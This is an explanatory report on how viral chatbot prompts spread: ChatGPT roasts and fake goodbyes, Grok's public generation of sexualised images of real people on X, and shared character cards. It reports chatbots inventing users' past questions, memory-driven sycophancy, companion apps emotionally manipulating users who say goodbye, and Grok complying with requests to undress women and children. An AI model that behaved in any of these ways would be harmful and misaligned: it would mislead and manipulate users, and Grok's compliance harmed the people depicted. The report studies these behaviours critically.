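By early December 2026, people were asking ChatGPT to roast them, or make jokes at their expense. On 2 December, L'Italiano's *«Roast senza filtri», le tre parole da scrivere su ChatGPT* (2026) promoted a three-word Italian prompt meaning "roast without filters". Two days later, *ChatGPT Roast Trend* (Kumar, 2026) described screenshots of roasts as a viral trend but gave no measure of its reach. Some of the women in the 2025 trend had already asked for roasts, and in June 2026 Schwartz took up a "chatbot roast challenge" for TechRadar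 in *I tried asking ChatGPT to roast me* (2026).

None of these figures measures how many people used a prompt. The 14 million figure counts views of one repost of one person's joke, not uses of the prompt, and it excludes the original video and everyone else's versions. The "thousands" of caricatures are closer to a count of uses, since each took at least one request, but they exclude people who kept theirs private.

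The best figure for scale comes from a different trend. In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, and users widely shared pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote on X that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in little more than a week. His figures measure actual use, but they cover images of every kind. No such count exists for the 1980s-style portraits that spread in September 2026 through Instagram's "Add Yours" sticker, which invites viewers to post their own version.

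### How one line produces a personal answer

A roast needs facts about the user, which a three-word prompt doesn't contain, while a Ghibli picture or a 1980s portrait needs only a photograph. In an example from Zazoom's *Roast senza filtri le tre parole da scrivere su ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT told one user that they do more due diligence before buying a €250 hob than Google did before buying YouTube.

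The facts come from ChatGPT's memory, which presumably added the hob and its price to the context before the model read the request. The request sets the tone. Because the user asked for a roast, the model treats careful shopping as a fault and exaggerates it. If the same user had said goodbye, the model might have mentioned the hob as a fond memory of an afternoon spent comparing appliances.

The model generates the rest. The comparison with Google would suit anyone who had researched a purchase for too long, but it sounds personal because it appears next to a real hob and a real price.

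ChatGPT has to fill in much more when a prompt asks for the user's most ridiculous question of the year. It would need to compare all of the user's questions, but memory gives it only a selection. It told one woman that hers was "probably something like" asking, at three in the morning, why life is like this, then offered to roast the real question if she could remember it. The Daily Dot found that a number of the answers people posted were invented in this way. A Reddit user explained that ChatGPT checks only what it has saved in memory, which is slightly out of date. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on earlier chats, but it still doesn't reread a whole year of them for each answer.

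Users can't easily tell when ChatGPT invents a past question, because they have forgotten most of what they asked. One Reddit user had no memory of asking how to dump four metric tons of shaving cream on somebody until the trend brought it up. The question was probably real, since the user then recalled that ChatGPT had refused to help, but a made-up one might have seemed just as familiar.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots personalise too much, covers a related failure called memory-level sycophancy, in which a model confirms a memory that it doesn't have. It presents the model with plausible but false memories and checks whether the model rejects them. The TikTok prompt makes the same mistake easy by assuming that the model has a full record to search. One of the goodbye replies reported "roughly 900 instances of the word CHAT" in a user's history. Unless ChatGPT had searched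 that history, it had nothing to count, so the number was probably a guess.

People also forget what they have just told ChatGPT, which explains much of their surprise at the result. An X user who tried the caricature prompt wrote that ChatGPT "knows way too much about me" and that perhaps she should cut her hair. She may have been joking, but any selfie she uploaded would have shown her hair. IBTimes UK advises people who haven't used ChatGPT much to type in their hobbies and personality traits, and admits that this makes the result less surprising.

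### Statements that fit almost anyone

The self-insight prompts ask for a judgement of character, which is harder to check than a physical detail. ChatGPT told one person who tried the God prompt that they lived in "a constant state of tension between being extraordinary and feeling unseen", and the person said they were "gobsmacked". Many people could recognise themselves in that description.

The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated the effect in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what they believed was their own result. All 39 had the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. One said that the reader had a great need to be liked and admired. The students rated the description about 4.3 out of 5 on average and marked about ten of the 13 statements as true.

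A short calculation shows why a list of such statements is so convincing. Suppose that each statement fits 80% of people, close to the rate in Forer's class, and that a chatbot's answer contains ten of them. If the statements are independent, the chance that at least seven fit a given reader is

P(7) + P(8) + P(9) + P(10) ≈ 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.88

Nearly nine in ten readers would therefore find the answer mostly right, even if the model had no information about them. With memory on, the model can add two or three true details, which may make the general statements look like conclusions drawn from evidence.

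Some TikTok users noticed this. One called the God prompt's answers "very 'astrology' like", and another was surprised that anyone found them accurate without having told ChatGPT about their private life. The second comment suggests a limit to the comparison with Forer. His students got nothing that was specifically about them, whereas a heavy user of ChatGPT may get some true and specific observations. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the answers is specific to the user. A researcher could test this by giving people either their own answer or a stranger's, without saying which, and asking how well it fits. If the ratings were similar, ChatGPT's memory would be adding little.

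### Memory and flattery

An answer can also please people because it agrees with them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether knowing the user makes a model more sycophantic. Thirty-eight US college students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without each student's history, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

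A memory profile, which condenses a user's history into its main details, had the largest effect on three of the models, increasing overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so personal information doesn't fully explain the effect.

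Jain and colleagues tested separately whether two of the models slanted their explanations of political topics towards a student's politics. The models did so only when they could infer the student's views from the conversations. According to the students, GPT 4.1 Mini inferred their views fairly accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%.

All of those models are now old, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) had similar results. It tested 14 models and found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the question, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens of other text separated the profile from the question. A viral prompt is often the first message in a new chat, with little text between it and what ChatGPT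 remembers about the user, so it probably resembles the condition with the largest effect.

Neither study asked models to describe their users, so the size of the effect in answers to these prompts is unknown. Users disagree about how bad the problem still is. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* covers complaints that ChatGPT flatters people as much as ever, but the writer's own five tests "told a different story".

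Roasts are often flattering. construct22's *The group chat where your AI talks behind your back* offers a prompt that has ChatGPT invent a chat in which AI models gossip about the user. The real result it prints contains criticism that most people would be happy to share: the models complain that a man who wants to retire keeps planning ambitious businesses, and that even his hobbies are ready for investors.

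### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In one widely shared reply to the fake goodbye, ChatGPT looked back over a woman's pregnancy, her newborn's sleep logs and her trouble at work. The reply ended, "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting. Love you, friend." Some commenters joked about it, while others were disturbed that an app was "competing with a newborn" for a mother's attention.

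*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) is the closest research, though it studied six popular AI companion apps rather than ChatGPT. The researchers collected each app's replies to 200 farewells. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the reply used emotional manipulation, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a reason to stay.

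Across five of the six apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had expected it to behave differently. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon.

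The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six messages, chosen at random. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
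| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

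The 37.4% figure may not apply to ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded general assistants and studied apps that sell an emotional relationship, most of which earn more when people stay longer. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character in a romance or an adventure may grab someone's arm because it fits the story. Even among companion apps, the rate ranged from zero to 59%, so there is no typical rate to apply to other products.

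The researchers also used new accounts or fresh chats so that nothing would carry over, while the fake goodbye depends on months of memory. They said ordinary goodbyes, whereas the TikTok users threatened to delete the app for good, which invites a more dramatic reply. Only 12% to 23% of the earlier conversations the researchers examined between people and three chatbots, including Flourish, contained any farewell.

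The famous reply might not have counted as manipulation. It told the woman to go and enjoy "that sweet baby and real life", which hardly discourages her from leaving, though "I'll be here waiting" could make her feel guilty. The News International stresses that nobody had asked for that line. But she had told a chatbot with a long record of her life that she was leaving for good, and an affectionate answer is a likely continuation of such a message.

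### How the answer advertises the prompt

When someone posts a personal reply from ChatGPT, other people see what the prompt can do and want to know what ChatGPT would write about them. A funny picture gives viewers the whole joke, but to satisfy this curiosity they have to use the prompt themselves, and they can then post their own replies. They don't need the exact wording, because telling ChatGPT "I'm deleting the app" is enough.

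The screenshots people see are not typical. Suppose that 100,000 people try the goodbye prompt and 1% of them get a reply striking enough to post. Everyone else sees those 1,000 moving farewells and none of the other 99,000 replies. In Tensor Trust, players copied attacks that the game had scored as successful. On TikTok, the closest equivalent to a score is the audience's reaction, and audiences reward funny or uncanny answers whether or not they are true.

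Misunderstanding can also help a prompt spread. IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026) reports that some viewers thought Cross's farewell was real and worried about how isolated she must be. She later explained that it was a TikTok trend. People who argued over whether she needed help also showed the prompt to others.

News sites then pass the prompts on to readers who may never open TikTok. This is broadcast spread, like a celebrity's post on Facebook, and it can also create new variants. For the 1980s portraits, The News International's *Instagram's ChatGPT '80s photo trend goes viral* (2026) printed three prompts, for a Bollywood studio portrait, a family snapshot and a disco scene. Sites also copy each other. L'Italiano and Zazoom ran the "roast senza filtri" story under the same headline on the same morning, and Zazoom credited a third site, Open. Counting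 articles would therefore exaggerate the trend, because all three came from one piece of reporting.

OpenAI pays some creators to promote ChatGPT, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reported in September 2026. 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026) cites 61 Instagram posts with a ChatGPT partner hashtag in June, 122 in July and 141 in August. These figures exclude any paid posts without such a hashtag. The creators included people who post about fitness, travel and parenting, and the campaign presented ChatGPT as part of everyday life.

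In August, OpenAI also took a group of creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley. Sataua (2026) reports in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* that OpenAI described the trip as hands-on experience with its new work tools and as standard practice in the industry. Many followers objected, mostly because of the environmental impact of data centres. An OpenAI spokesperson said in SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* that the company values creators as it does "traditional media and other marketing partners".

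There is no evidence that OpenAI paid for any of the five trends. Cross's video appears to show an influencer joining in a joke. Still, OpenAI gets free publicity from the joke about how hard ChatGPT is to delete, which has much the same message as a campaign to make it seem like an everyday companion.

### Harmless play?

Most people who try these prompts seem to be having fun, and critics may be taking a joke too seriously, since a roast isn't meant to be believed. The critics' main concerns are privacy, false beliefs about oneself and attachment to the chatbot, and the evidence for these harms is uneven.

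The loss of privacy is the easiest to see because it happens in the posts. Kumar warns people to be careful about what they tell AI platforms, but a roast or a goodbye draws mostly on what the user has already told ChatGPT, so the new disclosure comes when the user posts the answer. Millions of strangers learned about a birth, a baby's sleep and a conflict at work from the famous farewell, and neither the baby nor the colleagues had a say. People who use the caricature prompt can also give OpenAI something new, a clear photograph to go with their job.

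Users can read an answer before they post it, and some are careful about what they reveal. The man whose AI gossip appears on construct22 gave his permission, and the page changed his name and a few other identifying details. The prompts can also help users, since a person startled by a roast learns what ChatGPT remembers and can delete it.

Believing something false about oneself matters more with the self-insight prompts than with the jokes. A Reddit user wrote that one such exchange had been "more effective than five years of therapy", and the God prompt reportedly made someone cry. Forer's students showed how readily people accept a description that isn't based on them, and research on sycophancy gives some reason to expect that a model with access to memory will tell people what they want to hear. But a general statement can still start useful reflection. Nobody has followed these users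 to find out whether they changed their lives because of an answer, or whether it helped them.

The evidence on attachment comes mainly from people who use chatbots very differently from TikTok users who pretend to delete ChatGPT. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Shaking and Crying'* (2026) describes panic and heartbreak among people who had ended romantic relationships with AI companions. A joke video is poor evidence that its maker is lonely. But people who do feel attached, including those who believe they have awakened a persona, can use the same prompt. If one of them says they are really leaving and ChatGPT replies that it loves them and will be waiting, leaving may become harder. These users may also be the least likely to post the reply, so we could learn little from public screenshots about how often this happens.

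## The requests to undress people that spread on X through Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public through an account on X, the social network xAI owns, whereas ChatGPT's roasts and farewells stay private unless the user posts them. Anyone can write "@grok" and a request under another person's post, and Grok answers in the same thread. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users sent this account large numbers of requests to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Anyone reading a thread could see the request, the person in the photograph and the result, and could send a similar request within seconds.

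A request needed only a few words, and the people who wrote these requests weren't trying to give others something to reuse. The requests therefore weren't prompt templates in the strict sense, but other users could see one that worked and copy it. Someone who copies a roast prompt gets jokes about themselves, whereas someone who imitated one of these requests could target the same stranger as the original, so one photograph could lead to a series of altered versions.

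### Ordinary use of Grok on X

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled 41,735 public interactions with Grok between mid-August and mid-November 2025, before the surge in requests to undress people. About 51% involved looking for information, 21.7% checking facts and 12.4% creative requests, and some interactions fell into more than one category. Only 0.1% of Grok's posts included an image or video.

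More than 7.1 million posts called on the Grok account in the last week of August alone, but hardly anyone read a typical answer. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, and the average was 147. The posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. Users tended to call on Grok hours later, when most readers had moved on.

At these levels, the requests would have had trouble spreading by imitation from one reply to the next. If a reply gets 147 views on average, about 0.7% of those views would have to lead to a similar request for the reproduction number (R) to reach 1. If viewers imitated requests at the same rate as Twitter users shared the tweets of people they followed, 0.27%, R would be only about 0.4. A picture of an undressed person probably attracts more views than a fact-check, and nobody seems to have published view counts for the January replies.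 Still, growth on the scale that followed probably needed something that many people saw at once.

### From 29 December to 8 January

X launched the new image feature on 29 December, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. A caption in a reprint of the article, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised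 images in days*, gives a figure of nearly 600,000 a day for the surge.

By 4 January the request had become a joke. A post from that day, reproduced by TechSpot, contrasts the flying cars that people in 1960 expected by 2026 with the reality of asking Grok to put a man in a bikini. A crueller variant, which Futurism dates to 7 January, added Nazi symbols to sexualised pictures of women, one of whom was a Holocaust survivor.

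Fatimah (2026) quotes a post from Grok's account in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. Because the model writes that account's replies, it is hard to tell whether this was a statement by the company. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world were objecting by that day.

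### How many images

The research group AI Forensics made the earliest of the four main estimates. In its report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or swimwear, and 81% of those people presented as women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions.

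Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the Grok account's images over 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. That is about 160,000 for the day, though some pages mistakenly give 6,700 as the daily total.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41% of everything Grok posted, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports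 that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised, from which the Center estimated a total of about 3 million.

| Source | Images examined | What they counted | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% | No estimate |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Suggestive or undressing images | 85% | 6,700 |
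| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |

The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes mostly from whom the researchers counted. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the Center's 3 million images showed women, or about 43% of Grok's output. Women in minimal clothing also made up about 43% of Bouchaud's sample (0.53 × 0.81). Three analyses with different samples thus put sexualised images of women at 41% to 43% of Grok's output. All three used AI models to sort the pictures, so they could share some errors, but their agreement makes the Times estimate look sound.

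Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. TechSpot reports that she found 85% of Grok's images to be sexualised. If 6,700 sexualised images an hour made up 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 190,000 images a day, but the Times count averages nearly 490,000. Her analysis may have covered only some of the images, or a day when Grok posted fewer.

None of the four measured consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted photorealistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, which would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. The totals measure how much sexualised imagery Grok posted. The number of images that wronged someone must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

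The Center's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, comes from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud's sample was the same size and contained 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing, which would imply a lower rate, though the dates and criteria differed. Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, but 23,000 is the middle of the Center's range, not its minimum, and the Center didn't use a legal definition. Even the lowest of these figures would mean thousands of sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

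### What easy editing explains

Making a sexualised fake of a real person used to mean finding a tool, uploading a photograph of the target, generating the picture in private and then posting it somewhere else (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). On X, the tool was part of the site, the photograph was often already there, and Grok's reply published the result. According to Conger and colleagues, one of the largest forums for such fakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced that many sexualised images of women in about five hours, though videos take more work than pictures.

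Comparing the totals from the Times and the Center gives a rough idea of how much the feature itself mattered. The Center's figures imply about 4.62 million images from 29 December to 8 January, while the Times counted a little over 4.4 million from 31 December. The difference of 120,000 to 220,000 images should belong to 29 and 30 December, which works out to 60,000 to 110,000 a day, compared with 13,000 to 27,000 a day in the week before. So Grok's output had probably at least doubled before Musk posted anything, and it then increased another fourfold to eightfold. However, the two organisations may have counted images differently, and Engadget gives 9 January as the last day of the Center's period, which would make the early rise smaller.

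X also made it harder to create these images on 8 January (9 January in some reports), when it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of images then dropped significantly, evidently because many people wouldn't pay for what they had done for free.

An easy-to-use image editor doesn't necessarily lead to a trend of requests to undress people. The trend that followed the launch of ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025 is remembered for its Ghibli-style pictures.

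### What Grok would and wouldn't refuse

Bouchaud describes teenagers, most of them girls, who posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Under one such post, male users added requests, some extremely explicit, to sexualise or degrade the girl in the picture. Grok complied with every example in the report. These users didn't rely on the elaborate wording of the DAN prompts because they had no refusals to get around.

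Some evidence suggests that this reflected xAI's priorities. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of its three reports had mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

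Nobody has published a refusal rate for those weeks. All four estimates are based on images that Grok posted, so they exclude every request it refused. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered 62% of the posts that called on it in the autumn, but that figure covers requests of every kind. A missing reply also isn't necessarily a refusal, because unpaid users had stricter usage limits.

Conger and colleagues report that after X introduced a stricter rule in mid-January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still made pictures of them in other close-fitting clothes. This change is the best evidence that xAI could have stopped many of these images earlier.

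Refusing the rest is harder, because many requests look harmless out of context. Fontana and colleagues studied conversations from after the restrictions and found that most of the abusive requests asked for changes to clothing, often in small steps. A filter that looks for sexual words would miss many of them. The same outfit change may be fine in a shop's own advertisement but abusive in a stranger's holiday photograph, so the system has to consider both the picture and the request.

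### What people imitated

Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of these replies were under someone else's original post. Other people could therefore easily see the requests, and sometimes several people made them under the same photograph. At least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image, whereas in the autumn creative requests of every kind made up only 12.4%.

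Musk's picture is the most obvious candidate for the one people imitated. The timing fits, and so does a change in who appeared in the images. In Bouchaud's sample, which ended the day after Musk's post, people in minimal clothing who didn't present as women accounted for about 10% of all images. In the Center's sample, which ran for another week, sexualised images without women accounted for about 21%. Many users may have been repeating the joke about men in bikinis. However, the Center's definition included some pictures that Bouchaud's would have excluded.

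Musk posted only two days after the feature launched, so the timing doesn't show how much he contributed to the spread. News of a free tool would have spread without him, through press reports and the replies themselves. Similar wording is also weak evidence of copying because, as with "TLDR", the requests are so short that two people can easily write the same thing independently.

X could investigate this with its own records. It knows which users saw a request before making one, and could compare them with similar users who hadn't seen one, much as Chen and colleagues did with the attacks in Tensor Trust. Outsiders can't make that comparison. Fontana and colleagues applied for data on Grok under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, but X turned them down. They instead collected public conversations through ten accounts of their own, which they admit probably broke X's rules.

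The three causes also strengthened each other. Each time Grok complied, it published another example for people to imitate, and easy editing let more of the people who saw it do so. Their effects are hard to separate because X's restrictions both made abusive images harder to produce and removed the examples from view. Grok's website and app, where people made images in private, would be a useful comparison, but xAI hasn't published figures for them.

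### What the restrictions left open

Futurism reports that after the paywall of 8 January, paying users could still use the tool to undress people in images, and that Grok's website continued to generate graphic images for free.

According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X announced on 14 January that Grok's account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Outside that account, Grok would block such images only where they were illegal. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that people could still use the app and website to generate sexual content in private.

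X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. South West Londoner reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which X removed none of the intimate images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity over three weeks, but quickly removed similar images reported for copyright infringement.

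To see what continued, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still retrievable for 50,041. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

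Fontana and colleagues stress that 3% is a lot for a system that makes millions of posts. But that is 3% of the conversations involving an image, which were only about one in 40, so about 0.075% of all conversations were abusive. If Grok was still posting about 314,000 replies a day, as it was in the autumn, there were roughly 235 abusive conversations a day. The Times estimate for January is equivalent to 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Fontana and colleagues used a stricter definition and couldn't see deleted posts or private use. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times, so public abuse through Grok had probably fallen enormously.

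X's restrictions may not fully explain the decline, since viral trends usually fade anyway. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they draw no conclusion about the change. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied, usually in a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, though it slightly exceeded 6% on one day.

By then a small group was making many of the requests. Of the 839 users who made the confirmed requests, the 170 who made more than one accounted for 56.2% of the cases. Nine people accounted for 20.3%, about 34 cases each. Repeat users don't need to see someone else's request before making another, so imitation probably mattered less than it had in January.

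The targets were still mostly women, with about 81% presenting as feminine, and 86% of the conversations targeted one person. The researchers estimated that 22.7% of targets were private individuals, but the model that sorted people into public roles was right only 52% of the time, so this figure is very unreliable. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the Grok platform.

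### Investigations, lawsuits and a new ban

xAI and X have blamed users from the start. TechSpot quotes an X spokesperson who said in January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued one of its own users for the first time, accusing a man in South Carolina of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was defending itself at the time against lawsuits that made the opposite argument.

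Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, along with X and SpaceX on 23 November. Both states allege under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards is an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend on what the courts count as one violation.

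The company replied in a statement that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That may describe some of the persistent users of February and March, but it poorly describes early January, when people made blunt requests in public and Grok did what they asked. The courts have not yet decided either case.

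Regulators have moved slowly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that it has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and hasn't issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the law behind the case doesn't let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images. X's January restrictions had left that service largely open.

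The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026, and Vergnolle describes it as still under way on 3 December. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X should have included it in its risk reports, and that the Commission should say so. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, explain that this fine concerned X's blue checkmarks. They add that the US government is supporting X's attempt to have it annulled.

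The EU has also changed its AI Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 December 2026 and the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional agreement also covered systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A ban limited to purpose-built "nudification" apps might not have covered Grok, which is a general image tool.

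Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the ones it had. In June, one country's regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU hadn't yet fully decided how to divide enforcement of the ban between national authorities and its own AI Office.

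## Shared characters and companion personas

A request to Grok was finished once the picture appeared, but people who share chatbot characters try to write ones that will last through hours or months of conversation. Other users can often talk to these characters without copying anything. On Character.AI, a website with millions of user-written characters, a visitor picks one and starts typing.

### How a character card works

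A character card is a set of labelled fields. The labels vary between services, but a card usually describes who the character is and how they behave, and includes an opening message and some sample dialogue. Here is an invented example.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Doris |
| Description | Doris has run the lost-property office at a small railway station for thirty years. The user has come in to look for something. |
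| Personality | Dry, patient and nosy. Speaks in short sentences. |
| Opening message | "Umbrella, is it? It's usually an umbrella." |
| Sample dialogue | When a visitor asks about a glove, Doris replies, "Left or right? I've got forty lefts." |

The software normally places the description, personality and sample dialogue in the context before the conversation. It then adds the opening message as if the model had already written it. The opening message sets the scene for the user, and together with the sample dialogue it gives the model examples of how Doris talks. If her remarks in those examples are short and dry, the model is more likely to write more like them.

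In a long conversation, Doris may stop sounding like herself. Like any template, her card makes up less of the context as the chat goes on. Its influence may not shrink as quickly, because developers train models to keep following instructions of this kind. But the model also reads its own earlier replies. If Doris gives one long, gushing answer, it becomes another example of how she talks, more recent than anything on the card. Users' questions can also change how she talks. After twenty questions about tax returns, most of the context shows a helpful tax adviser. And when a conversation grows too long for the model to read, the software has to drop or summarise the oldest messages, so Doris may lose track of what the user came in to find.

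A change of model has a more direct effect. The card is part of the context, but the model determines how likely each answer is. Many remarks would count as "dry", and a new model will tend to produce different ones. Programs such as SillyTavern let people load a card from a file and run it on a model of their choice, so someone can copy every word of Doris's card and still get a different character from the one her author knew.

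### Three million characters

Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Their program started with the users whose characters appeared on the site's front page, moved on to everyone those users followed, and continued in this way until it had visited more than two-thirds of the users it had found. It took up to five random characters from each user it visited. The main analysis covers the opening messages, or "greetings", of 2,135,118 characters whose greetings are mainly in English.

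Most of the chatbots had very little text written for them. Creators could write a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000, but only 33% of the chatbots had a long description and 4% had a definition. One of the most popular, the manga villain Sukuna, had 333 million chats by the site's count and greets users with "Bow down before me, you fool." Such a short greeting can work because the model has presumably learned about Sukuna from its training data, but much of his personality therefore depends on the model.

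About 1.6% of the Character.AI characters in the sample accounted for over 80% of the chats. The median character had 373 chats and one like. The popularity of Facebook status variants was similarly uneven, but Character.AI's figures measure use instead of reposts, and such data is rare for shared prompts. The sample probably overrepresents popular creators, since the crawl began on the front page and followed users' connections.

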